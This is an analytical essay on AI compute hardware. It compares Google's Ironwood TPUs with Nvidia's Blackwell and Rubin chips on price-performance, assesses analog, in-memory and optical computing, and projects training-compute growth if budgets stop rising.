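Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's speed and costs Amazon about $4,000, so it delivers 4.4 times the H100's performance per dollar. But an H100 probably costs Nvidia about the same or less to make, so Amazon would get more computing for its money from H100s if it could buy them at manufacturing cost.

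### Ironwood and Blackwell

Ironwood and the GB200 are easier to compare, because both have 192 gigabytes of memory and their 8-bit speeds are within 8% of each other. Ironwood's advantage again depends on which price the comparison uses:

| What the dollar pays for | Ironwood's peak speed per dollar relative to GB200 |
|---|---|
| The chip, at Google's purchase price and Nvidia's sale price | 2.9× |
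| Hourly ownership cost, for Google | 1.6× |
| A finished rack, sold to a customer | 1.6× |
| Hourly cost, for a customer renting from Google | up to 1.3× |
| Manufacturing the chip | 1.2× |

The rack figure comes from Anthropic's purchase of 400,000 Ironwoods, which Patel and colleagues value at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. The GB200 rack costs $43,000 per GPU. Ironwood's small lead in the last row may be partly due to newer manufacturing. TSMC makes Ironwood on N3P, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), while the Blackwell dies use a version of N5.

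Patel and colleagues think TPUs could compare better with Nvidia's chips than peak speeds suggest, because Nvidia advertises clock speeds that its chips can't sustain. Even in tests designed to maximise speed, Blackwell reached only 70–80% of its peak. If an Ironwood ran at 40% utilisation during training and a GB300 at 30%, Google's cost per useful operation would be 62% lower. But those rates are assumptions, and at equal utilisation the saving would be about 50%.

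The first independent tests of models running on Ironwood support a smaller advantage. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran a model with 397 billion weights in 8-bit arithmetic. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced 5% more tokens than a B200 and 50% more per dollar at the price an outside buyer pays. Nearly all the gain per dollar therefore came from Ironwood's lower hourly cost.

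SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost at $1.03 an hour, and at that cost the gain was 77%. The difference between the two results implies that an outside buyer's cost is about $1.21 an hour.

Nvidia still led in 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300 racks, running more advanced serving software, also delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Google's Ironwood TPU at medium response times. Getting good results from Ironwood took hundreds of hours of engineering, most of it spent on a single model.

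Ironwood's lead over Blackwell may not extend to Rubin, Nvidia's newer chip. In July tests by Ibarra and colleagues, Rubin delivered five times as much performance per dollar as the Blackwell-based GB200 on DeepSeek R1.

### What lower margins would be worth

Competition has barely reduced Nvidia's margins so far. The company reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. It expects 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Higher memory prices could explain the expected fall, in which case buyers would gain nothing from it.

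Some discounts may not show up in a supplier's profit margin. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia invests in AI companies to avoid cutting its prices. They estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to buy TPUs, even though it had not yet installed any.

If lower margins remove a share *s* of the all-in cost, then

**gain in price-performance = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)**

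Nesov calculated an upper bound on the gain from eliminating supplier margins by assuming that they make up 90% of the price of an H100 server. The margin would then be about $30,000 of the $49,000 all-in cost, or roughly 60%. Removing it would raise price-performance 2.5-fold, equal to 2.7 years of progress at a rate of 1.4 times a year.

Dean's fourfold gain counts only the price of the chips, which would fall to a quarter if a 75% margin were cut to zero. Nesov objects that the margin is only about a quarter of a data centre's cost, based on figures of $22 billion for Nvidia's products in a one-gigawatt site costing about $50 billion.

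At a 75% gross margin, the share would be a third, but Nvidia couldn't give all of that up. Its operating expenses, including research, were 8% of revenue in the October quarter. The table uses the $22 billion and $50 billion figures for the rows that start from Nvidia's current margin:

| Case | Share of all-in cost removed | Gain | Years of progress at 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's gross margin falls to 60%, about what Broadcom earns on TPUs | 17% | 1.2× | 0.5 |
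| Nvidia's gross margin falls to 50% | 22% | 1.3× | 0.7 |
| Nesov's later estimate, with the whole margin removed | 25% | 1.3× | 0.9 |
| Nvidia covers its expenses but makes no profit | 30% | 1.4× | 1.0 |
| Nesov's upper bound | 60% | 2.5× | 2.7 |
| Dean's fourfold gain | 75% | 4× | 4.1 |

A gain of 1.2 to 1.4 times looks most realistic, because a supplier with no profit would have little reason to develop the next chip. Google already avoids Nvidia's margin on its TPUs. It could still save up to about $7,000 per Ironwood, before the cost of the added work, by doing Broadcom's work itself.

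If supplier margins fall before 2029, the extra computing will arrive while budgets are still growing, which will make the slowdown in the 2030s look sharper.

### Which gains can recur

Avoiding a supplier's margin is a one-time gain, and it would reverse if chips became scarce and margins rose again. Removing caches and instruction control is also a one-time gain. Jouppi and colleagues say that a block diagram of the TPU v2 still describes every training TPU through Ironwood, and that later generations mostly have more and larger versions of the same parts.

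Specialisation has made computing cheaper at a given time, but it has not clearly made it improve faster. TPUs' 16-bit performance per watt has improved by a factor of 1.4 a year and their performance per dollar by a factor of 1.24, no faster than GPUs. Recurring gains come from better manufacturing, memory and packaging, which Nvidia can use too.

A developer who switched from GB200 racks to Ironwood racks at Anthropic's price would get 1.6 times as much peak computing per dollar. Spread over ten years, that gain is only 5% a year. Designers could repeat the gain by specialising further, as Google has with separate chips for training and running models, but each new chip costs more to design and is useful for fewer jobs.

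## Analog, in-memory and optical computing for neural networks

Every chip compared so far stores numbers as bits and multiplies them with logic gates. An analog chip instead represents a number as a physical quantity, such as a voltage or the brightness of a light beam, and uses a physical law to multiply. Developers of these chips often claim energy savings of 100-fold or more. That is much more than number formats, packaging or profit margins could still provide, so it matters how much of the saving remains in a complete system.

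### Multiplying with electric currents

In-memory computing does arithmetic inside the memory that holds a model's weights, so the weights don't have to move. The analog version uses a crossbar, a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. The current through each resistor equals its conductance times the voltage across it, and currents that flow into the same wire add up.

The systolic array described earlier multiplied the inputs 5 and 6 by the weights 2, 1, 3 and 4. A crossbar can do the same job with 10 microsiemens of conductance for each unit of weight and 10 millivolts for each unit of input:

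| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 50 millivolts | 20 µS passes 1.0 µA | 10 µS passes 0.5 µA |
| Row 2, at 60 millivolts | 30 µS passes 1.8 µA | 40 µS passes 2.4 µA |
| Total current | 2.8 µA | 2.9 µA |

If 0.1 microamps counts as one unit, the answers are 28 and 29, as before. All the multiplications and additions happen at once. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

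Digital in-memory computing also keeps the weights in place, but it puts small digital multipliers and adders beside the memory cells. Its results are exact and need no conversion. The memory is usually SRAM, which takes up a lot of space.

### Multiplying with light

An optical chip can do the same sum with modulators, which let through an adjustable share of the light. The chip splits two beams, with brightness 5 and 6, into two equal copies each, one for each column. In the first column, the modulators pass 20% of the first beam's copy and 30% of the second's. In the second column, they pass 10% and 40%. A detector at the end of each column adds up the light it receives. If we ignore that splitting halves each beam's brightness, the first detector measures 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8 and the second measures 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.9.

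Interferometers work with the amplitude of the light wave, which can be positive or negative. Two waves meet, and a small delay in one of them controls how far they reinforce or cancel each other. With a setting θ, inputs *a* and *b* come out as

***a* cos θ + *b* sin θ** and **−*a* sin θ + *b* cos θ**

If cos θ is 0.8 and sin θ is 0.6, inputs of 5 and 6 become 7.6 and 1.8. An interferometer can't create light, so the squares add up to 61 before and after. To represent any four weights, a chip needs two interferometers with adjustable dimming between them, and larger matrices need a mesh of them.

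Light doesn't have to charge a wire to cross a chip, so optical multiplication itself uses very little energy. But random variation in the number of photons limits accuracy, and each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many photons.

### Why a 100-fold saving becomes threefold

Analog hardware saves energy only on the work it takes over. If it reduces a share *f* of a system's energy by a factor *s*, then

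**overall saving = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)**

Suppose 70 of every 100 joules go to work that an analog array can do with a hundredth of the energy. Those 70 joules become 0.7, the other 30 stay, and the system uses 30.7 joules. The overall saving is only about 3.3-fold, and even a perfect array couldn't improve on that by much:

| Share of energy affected | Overall saving if that share falls 10-fold | 100-fold | To zero |
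|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (arithmetic in an H100) | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 70% | 2.7× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |

In-memory chips can do better than the first row because they also avoid fetching the weights. The saving shrinks again across the whole data centre. GPUs use about 40% of the power there, so making them 3.3 times as efficient would reduce the site's energy use by a factor of 1.4 if nothing else changed.

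*EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) describes the EN100, a small analog accelerator card for laptops and other devices outside data centres. EnCharge's chief executive says publicly reported chips of this type have reached 150 trillion operations per joule for matrix multiplication, 15 to 30 times better than digital. The whole EN100 card performs about 24 trillion operations per joule, which is only 2.4 to 5 times better than the same digital baseline.

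Nvidia's Rubin GPU does 8 to 10 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, or 15 to 19 trillion 4-bit ones. EnCharge hasn't said which number format its figure for the EN100 uses, so the card's advantage over Rubin could be threefold or less than twofold. The EN100 also has much slower memory than Rubin, which saves power but limits what the card can do. Peddie calculates that the card could generate at most about 10 tokens a second with a model of 7 billion 8-bit weights, if the weights have to stream from its memory.

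### Converting between analog and digital

The rest of the computer is digital, so a crossbar needs a converter on every input and output. An *N* × *N* array does *N*² multiplications for 2*N* conversions. A 2 × 2 array does one multiplication per conversion, and a 256 × 256 array does 128.

Larger arrays need fewer conversions per operation but are less accurate, because resistance in the wires lowers the voltage that reaches distant cells. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits its arrays to 64 × 64 and adds the results of 16 of them digitally.

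Higher precision also takes more energy and chip area. An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights can need 20 bits. No efficient converter is that precise, so designers round the result to far fewer bits. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, say that 4 to 8 bits can be enough for circuits that solve matrix equations, because these can split numbers into slices and refine the answer repeatedly. But for neural networks with many layers, they describe an "ADC wall", where converting the results to digital form uses more energy and area than the analog arithmetic. Several of them work for anabrid, which makes analog computers, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

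A chip could avoid most conversions by keeping the signal analog from one layer to the next, but noise would then build up.

### Noise, drift and slow writing

A memory cell's conductance rarely matches the intended value exactly, and it can drift afterwards. Ulmann and colleagues conclude that developers have to at least fine-tune a network on the analog chip that will run it, and may have to recalibrate it later. They can't train the network once and copy its weights onto any analog chip.

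Language models perform badly without such preparation. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.98% on a reasoning task under analog noise. Training a small set of extra weights to compensate for the noise raised the score to 70.74%, but a digital version with the same training scored about 15 points higher.

IBM's researchers have had better results by training the whole model to tolerate noise. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) adapted two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, in this way. Under analog noise, the adapted models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. This is good evidence that noise need not ruin a small model. But because the adapted models only match 4-bit digital versions, analog chips have to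 compete with 4-bit digital chips, which already save most of the energy that 16-bit chips use.

Writing new weights is slow, and it wears out some types of cell. To program flash, for instance, a chip erases a whole block and then sets the cells one by one. These limits matter little for a model that stays in place for months, but they are a serious problem if the model is too large for the chip, because the chip then has to keep loading new weights.

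Leroux and colleagues store the key-value cache, which flash isn't suited to hold, in cells that keep charge on a capacitor and take only about 10 nanoseconds to write. But the charge leaks, and in their simulation a stored value fades to about 85% of its original size before the chip replaces it. A complete model would run more slowly, so values would have longer to fade. Newer types of transistor could hold the charge much longer.

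### The digital work left over

Between 95% and 99% of the operations in running a model are matrix multiplications, according to Peddie. But a small share of operations can take a large share of the energy, and the attention hardware of Leroux and colleagues is a clear case:

| Part of the design | Energy per token for one attention head | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analog arrays and the circuits that read them | 1.8 nanojoules | 30% |
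| Converters for writing new values | 0.3 nanojoules | 5% |
| Digital control and routing | 4.0 nanojoules | 65% |

Even if the analog parts used no energy at all, the total would fall by less than a third.

Leroux and colleagues nevertheless report using 90,000 times less energy than an RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming GPU. Much of that difference arises because the GPU was almost idle, generating text for a single user with only 12 attention heads. It used about 2 nanojoules per operation, roughly 3,000 times as much as an H100 running at full speed. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, the researchers claimed a saving of up to four orders of magnitude instead of five, as quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Analog IMC attention mechanism for fast and energy efficient LLMs*.

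A fairer comparison would be with a digital chip that spends most of its energy reading the key-value cache from HBM, at 5 picojoules per bit. The analog design would use about 1,700 times less energy than such a chip with a 16-bit cache, and 400 times less than one with a 4-bit cache. Most of that saving comes from keeping the cache on the chip. One attention head with 1,024 tokens takes up an estimated 0.5 mm². A cache that takes up one gigabyte in 16-bit numbers would need about 1,900 mm² to serve one user, which is more silicon than both dies of a B200. Stacking the cells could reduce the footprint.

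### How large the electrical prototypes are

Analog chips have already run real but small neural networks. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that stored 45 million weights in more than 140 million phase-change memory cells across five chips. The chips lacked the digital processors and SRAM that a commercial product would need for the rest of the computation. *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model* (Mackin, Rasch and colleagues) later reported running a Transformer with 7.1 million weights on a similar chip. Its average score on seven language tests was 1.8% below the digital version's.

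Neither result solves the capacity problem of analog chips. A modern model has up to 100,000 times as many weights as the models in these results. Phase-change chips like these hold fewer than 70,000 weights per square millimetre, so Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion weights, would fill more than 100 wafers.

IBM and Micron have largely solved this problem by using 3D flash, which stacks memory cells in many layers. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) reports a density of 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, achieved by bonding a logic chip to a flash wafer. At that density, Ultra would need about 1.6 wafers. The test chip ran an image classifier with 11 million weights, while the remaining operations ran in software. Accuracy fell from 96.39% to 95.96% on a test with 10 categories of image, and from 79.8% to 76.57% on one with 100.

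The energy results are less impressive. The chip does 4.2 trillion operations per joule, the same as a GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic, but its errors are about as large as those from rounding the weights to 3 bits. The figure covers only repeated matrix multiplications, not the rest of the network. However, the logic chip uses an old 14-nanometre process. It also doesn't need to fetch weights, while a GPU reaches its peak efficiency only when it uses each weight many times.

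Narayanan and colleagues also list a digital in-memory chip from 2026 that does 63 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, 15 times as many as their own chip. It has no analog noise, but it holds only about 130,000 weights, and the efficiency figure leaves out the energy needed to reload them. Ultra would need more than four million such chips to hold all its weights at once. Digital in-memory computing therefore looks useful mainly as a better arithmetic unit inside an ordinary accelerator, where the weights still come from HBM.

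The products closest to sale are small as well:

| Chip | Status in late 2026 | Capacity or task | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCharge EN100 | Early access; no price or shipments announced | 32 GB of ordinary memory on the card | 24 for the whole card |
| TetraMem MLX300 | Design sent for manufacturing | 64 million 4-bit weights; audio, vision and small language models | Target of 50–80 |
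| Anatrix AX100 | First chips tested | Solving matrix equations | – |

The TetraMem figures come from *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026). Ultra would need about 8,600 of these chips, compared with two Rubin processors. Some companies now combine the two approaches. *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026) reports that the analog chip company Mythic is doing so with Videantis.

### What optical processors have achieved

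Lightmatter has built the most complete optical processor so far. The company's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a package of six chips that runs the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. The processor also generated text with a tiny model trained on Shakespeare, according to the company's *Building What Comes Next*. Its accuracy came close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining, which no earlier optical chip had managed on networks like these.

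The processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule in a 16-bit format, fewer than the H100's 1.4 trillion. The light takes 200 picoseconds to complete one matrix multiplication, but at the processor's stated speed, each core starts a new one only every 1 to 2 nanoseconds, so the surrounding electronics limit its speed. The electronics also have to keep about a million optical components stable as the temperature changes.

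Size is an even greater problem. Physics World reported that each of the four optical cores multiplies by a 128 × 128 matrix and measures 14 by 25 millimetres. That is about 47 weights per square millimetre, roughly 100,000 times fewer than in IBM and Micron's flash. An optical core can't hold a large model, so it has to load new weights constantly, which takes time and energy. Lightmatter acknowledges that data movement would remain a limit however efficient the arithmetic became, and it now concentrates on optical links between chips.

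Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids some of the conversions between analog and digital signals. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine in which 16 tiny LEDs send light through a modulator that holds the weights. Detectors add up the light, and analog circuits feed the result back to the LEDs. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds and pulls the signal back towards the same answer, which helps to correct noise. The machine converts the answer to digital form only after the signal has settled.

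The machine holds 256 weights with 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it works through 16 small networks in turn. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation 99.8% of the time. But a digital computer first has to shrink each picture from 784 numbers to 16. With the 256-weight network, that step uses 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the optical part.

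Kalinin and colleagues project that a future machine with 100 million weights, built from 25 modules, would perform 500 trillion operations per joule, more than 100 times the efficiency of a leading GPU. A model with 2 billion weights could need 1,000 modules, each about 4 centimetres across. The design suits networks that repeat the same layer until the result stops changing, which today's leading language models don't do.

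*High-clockrate free-space optical in-memory computing* (2026) shows how much such projections depend on scale. With converters, lasers and detectors included, the system could do about 3 trillion operations per joule, similar to a GPU. Its designers estimate that a much larger version could reach 500 trillion, because many more channels would share the energy used for conversion.

| Optical system | Size | Trillion operations per joule | Basis of the figure |
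|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Four 128 × 128 cores | 0.8 | Whole processor package |
| *High-clockrate free-space optical in-memory computing* | Small laser array | 3 | Estimate with suitable electronics |
| The same design, enlarged | 32 × 32 lasers | 500 | Projection |
| Kalinin and colleagues | 100 million weights | 500 | Projection |

Other optical work is at an earlier stage. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that fits into a standard rack unit and connects to PyTorch, the usual software for building models. The processor has nine inputs and three outputs, so it multiplies by 27 weights at a time.

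Published comparisons often overstate the advantage of optical chips. *Scalable photonic reservoir computing for parallel machine learning tasks* (2025) reports 0.0044 picojoules per operation, but this covers only the processing unit. The same table lists another optical chip at 6.22 picojoules, about nine times the figure for an H100. *What is next for LLMs* (2025), a review by optical researchers, concludes that the best optical systems already beat electronic ones by orders of magnitude. But it assumes that an Nvidia GPU does only 0.63 trillion operations per joule. A GB200 does 4.2 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic.

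Start-ups such as Extropic and Normal Computing are developing thermodynamic or probabilistic chips, which use noise instead of suppressing it. Their circuits fluctuate at random, and designers set the connections so that the fluctuations follow a chosen probability distribution. Reading the circuit then gives a random sample, which a digital chip would need many steps to compute. A language model makes only one random choice per token, after billions of multiplications, so these chips would help much more with other kinds of model.

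### Why training is harder than running a model

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so its developer can spend time setting them carefully. Training changes every weight at every step. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore suggests using analog chips to run models or make limited adjustments to them, and leaving full training to conventional accelerators.

A cell with 16 levels is too coarse for the small changes that training makes. If weights range from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are 0.13 apart, so an update of 0.001 is less than a hundredth of the gap and would be lost. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) stored small updates and wrote to the cell only when they added up to enough. This works, but the stored updates need their own memory, which brings back some of the data movement that analog computing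 was supposed to remove. They also kept the original weights fixed, in models with up to 8 billion of them, and trained only a small number of added weights.

The backward pass is also a problem. Ulmann and colleagues explain that analog circuits for it distort the gradients, and doing part of the work digitally requires converters between every pair of layers. Equilibrium propagation avoids this. The circuit settles twice, once freely and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer, and each weight changes according to the difference in voltage across its own device. The method applies to networks that settle into a state of minimum energy, which ordinary Transformers don't do.

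Frontier training adds another difficulty. Many of the chips usually hold identical copies of the weights, and analog chips that each distort the weights differently would effectively train slightly different models.

The experiments are small. IBM Research's *The future of analog AI hardware* describes a simulated three-layer network that learned to recognize handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for digital training. Kalinin and colleagues trained their optical networks on a digital computer.

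The newest result comes from the Chinese start-up Anatrix. Its AX100 chip solves a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds, and in tests it cut the computation needed to update two models by 92% and 56%, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). The models had 2.93 and 2.72 million parameters, according to RFID World's *首颗全集成模拟计算芯片流片* (2026). The chip speeds up a training method that solves equations to choose better updates. Most developers of large models use simpler methods, partly because solving those equations takes so much computation, so a more efficient solver could be valuable. But the forward and backward passes would still need ordinary chips.

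### Running models looks more promising

Analog chips have a better chance in the large and growing market for running models. According to *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), the saving should be larger when a model reads a prompt than when it writes, because memory usually limits writing. The paper predicts that arithmetic will become a bigger constraint relative to memory, because AI agents read long histories and servers handle many users at once.

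That shift helps chips that load weights from elsewhere. It weakens the case for storing every weight in an analog array, because a digital chip that serves many users at once can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them.

### Competing with digital chips that keep improving

A new technology has to beat the digital chips on sale when it is ready, not the ones on sale when its developers made their comparison. Kalinin and colleagues compared their projected 500 trillion operations per joule with 4.5 trillion for an H100, a 111-fold advantage. Against Rubin in 8-bit arithmetic, the advantage is already down to between 52- and 66-fold, and nobody has yet built the large machine. The table shows how long digital chips would take to close a gap if the analog design stood still:

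| Analog advantage today | Digital performance per watt grows 1.2× a year | 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 6.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 10× | 12.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 100× | 25 years | 18 years |

Analog designs will improve too, especially in their digital parts. But analog circuits gain less from new manufacturing nodes than logic does.

Even a lasting energy advantage would improve price-performance only a little. Four years of electricity costs about $6 for every $100 of hardware, so cutting energy use by a factor of 3.3 would lower the combined cost of hardware and electricity by only 4%. If digital efficiency grew slowly and electricity rose to $28 per $100 of hardware, the same saving would lower the combined cost by 15%.

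Analog chips would have to do more work per dollar of silicon to make computing much cheaper, and so far they do less. Narayanan and colleagues report 0.58 trillion operations a second per square millimetre, while the B200's dies perform about 3 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic. But the B200 is made on a much newer process, and IBM and Micron expect to shrink their circuits considerably. The B200 also needs expensive HBM, which the flash chip could partly replace. It is too early to say which would be cheaper, but there is no evidence yet that analog has a large cost advantage.

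### When analog and optical chips could matter

Proponents expect results within about a decade. The *AI+HW 2035* roadmap includes analog computing among its routes to a 1,000-fold efficiency gain by about 2035. Companies are already targeting the market for small devices, but Peddie still considered EnCharge's EN100, announced in May 2025, "pre-volume" in November 2026. Sceptics expect a much longer wait. The superforecasters who predicted the price of computing up to 2050 gave little weight to new technologies such as optical computing.

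The 2030s look like a realistic date for analog, in-memory or optical chips to reach data centres, since even a conventional accelerator takes two to three years to design, make and install. If a company demonstrated a convincing large chip in 2029, the chip could reach data centres in 2031 or 2032 and take several more years to win a large share of spending.

A convincing demonstration of inference would use a complete system and include its memory, converters, control circuits and cooling in the power figure. It would run a model with at least 100 billion weights, lose no more accuracy than a 4-bit digital version, and stay accurate for months. Independent testers would need to measure at least three times as many tokens per joule as on the best GPU rack of the same year, and clearly more tokens per dollar. Better energy efficiency alone would justify a higher forecast for performance per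 watt but hardly any change in the forecast for performance per dollar.

A fair test of analog training would be to train a model with several billion weights on a trillion tokens across many chips, with a final loss within about 1% of 16-bit training. Nvidia's 4-bit digital methods have roughly met that standard, but no analog or optical system has come close. Forecasts of training compute in the early 2030s should therefore assume no gain from these technologies, while forecasts for the later 2030s could include a small chance of a large gain.

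## Compute growth from hardware alone if spending stops rising

Vladimir Nesov calculated in 2025 that if budgets stop growing and all further growth in training compute comes from conventional hardware, repeating the growth of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

### Nesov's projection

*Slowdown After 2028* follows the largest training system of each period:

| Year | System | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Operations in one run | Cost |
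|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |

Peak speed grows by a factor of about 3.55 a year from 2022 to 2026, and Nesov extends that rate to 2028. The whole gain over six years is

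1.5 × 10²² ÷ 7.2 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2,000

After 2028 he holds the cost of the largest system at $140 billion, so that compute grows only with price-performance, at 1.4 times a year. The next 2,000-fold gain then takes

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 7.6 ÷ 0.336 ≈ 22.6 years

Training compute would go from doubling every six or seven months to doubling every two years.

### The projection with 2026 figures

Nesov's system for 2026 was about the right size. It has the speed of 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million.

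Nesov's system for 2028 now looks too large. It would match 15 million H100s, about as many as all the AI chips sold worldwide when Epoch AI counted them for *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A developer could train across several sites, but Nesov wrote in the comments that a 2-gigawatt site was more likely in 2028 than the 5-gigawatt site his trend implies.

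Prices have moved against the projection too. At Bernstein's estimate of $47.3 billion per gigawatt for a Vera Rubin site, $140 billion buys about 760,000 Rubin processors. What that means for the projection depends on the number format:

| | Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic | Rubin in 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s for $140 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Gain over GPT-4's system in 16-bit arithmetic | 420× | 1,800× |
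| Years to repeat that gain at 1.4× a year | 18 | 22 |
| Years at 1.3× a year | 23 | 29 |
| Years at 1.2× a year | 33 | 41 |

The gain comes close to Nesov's 2,000-fold estimate only if developers move from 16 to 8 bits, which they can't do again in the 2030s. On most price estimates for Rubin, price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 a year since the GB200. At those rates, another gain that size would take roughly 30 to 40 years instead of 22. But the rates come from one change of chip generation during a memory shortage, so they are a poor guide to two decades, and cheaper memory would bring the estimate back towards Nesov's.

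### How much of today's growth comes from hardware

Because the sources of growth multiply, their shares have to be worked out in logarithms:

**share of growth = ln(growth from one source) ÷ ln(total growth)**

Training compute is growing fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, which leaves a factor of 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43 for everything else. Higher spending therefore accounts for 78% of the growth and everything else for 22%. Direct estimates of price-performance give a similar share for everything else, 21% if price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and 25% if it improves by 1.49.

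The 27% share attributed to better chips earlier is based on speed per chip rather than speed per dollar. Epoch AI found yearly growth of 1.41 times in speed per chip, 1.69 times in the number of chips and 1.53 times in the length of training runs. But faster chips cost more, and release prices rose about 15% a year in the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues. Dividing 1.41 by 1.15 gives yearly growth of 1.23 times in speed per dollar, which lowers the share from better value to about 16%.

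Training runs may stop getting longer before budgets stop growing. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. Nesov assumes runs of three and a half months and expects them to lengthen once hardware growth slows. Going from three and a half months to nine would raise the compute per model 2.6-fold without a larger system. This one-time gain would equal almost three years of hardware progress at 1.4 times a year.

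### Ten years of growth at different rates

The table assumes the cost of the largest system stays flat. The third column shows how quickly developers get the same gain today, with training compute growing fivefold a year.

| Growth in price-performance per year | Gain in ten years | Time needed at today's pace | Years for a 2,000-fold gain | What would produce this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 2.6× | 7 months | 80 | Manufacturing and memory improve, but designers find no more large gains |
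| 1.2× | 6× | 14 months | 42 | Transistor density and chip design each add 1.1× a year, and silicon gets no cheaper per unit of area |
| 1.3× | 14× | 20 months | 29 | The pace since the A100 of 2020 continues |
| 1.4× | 29× | 25 months | 23 | New gains keep arriving as often as they did in the past |
| 1.5× | 58× | 30 months | 19 | The 1.4 trend continues, and one-time gains double useful computing over the decade |

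TSMC's plans multiply density by only 1.06 a year to 2029, so reaching even the table's lowest growth rate, 1.2 times a year, would require design and other savings to supply a further factor of 1.13 a year. At the highest rate, 1.5 times a year, a decade of growth would still increase compute by less than developers now get in three years.

### What counts as flat spending

Spending on AI chips is still rising, but more slowly. In Epoch AI's sales data, it rose 2.5-fold between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024, then 1.6-fold over the following year. Spending by the leading developers is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

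Frontier AI developers can keep growing for a while after the industry's total spending stops rising by taking a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A developer that doubled its share would gain about as much compute as it would from two years of hardware progress at 1.4 times a year.

In Nesov's main case, **the cost of the largest system stays flat**, so its compute grows only with price-performance.

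If yearly investment stays flat, the industry buys the same value of chips each year and keeps using the ones it already owns. Most of those are recent because purchases were growing until spending leveled off, so few wear out in the first years and the installed total keeps rising quickly.

Suppose that chips last five years and that the compute sold each year had been growing 2.5-fold, Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2024. Installed compute would then grow like this:

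| Years after investment levels off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that year, if price-performance grows 1.4× a year | 1.83× | 1.63× | 1.53× | 1.46× | 1.40× |
| Growth that year, if price-performance grows 1.2× a year | 1.71× | 1.49× | 1.37× | 1.29× | 1.20× |

After five years, the installed total is 1.7 or 2.2 times what price-performance alone would have given. Most of that extra compute would probably go to running models, since combining several generations of chips in one training run is awkward. Nesov assumes a training system can use two years of a company's purchases.

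Nesov thinks slowly growing spending is more realistic over two decades, and he bases his estimate on the dot-com boom. The largest projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the big cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If the leading AI company of 2050 can likewise spend three times $140 billion a year, and puts two years' spending into one system, that system would cost $840 billion.

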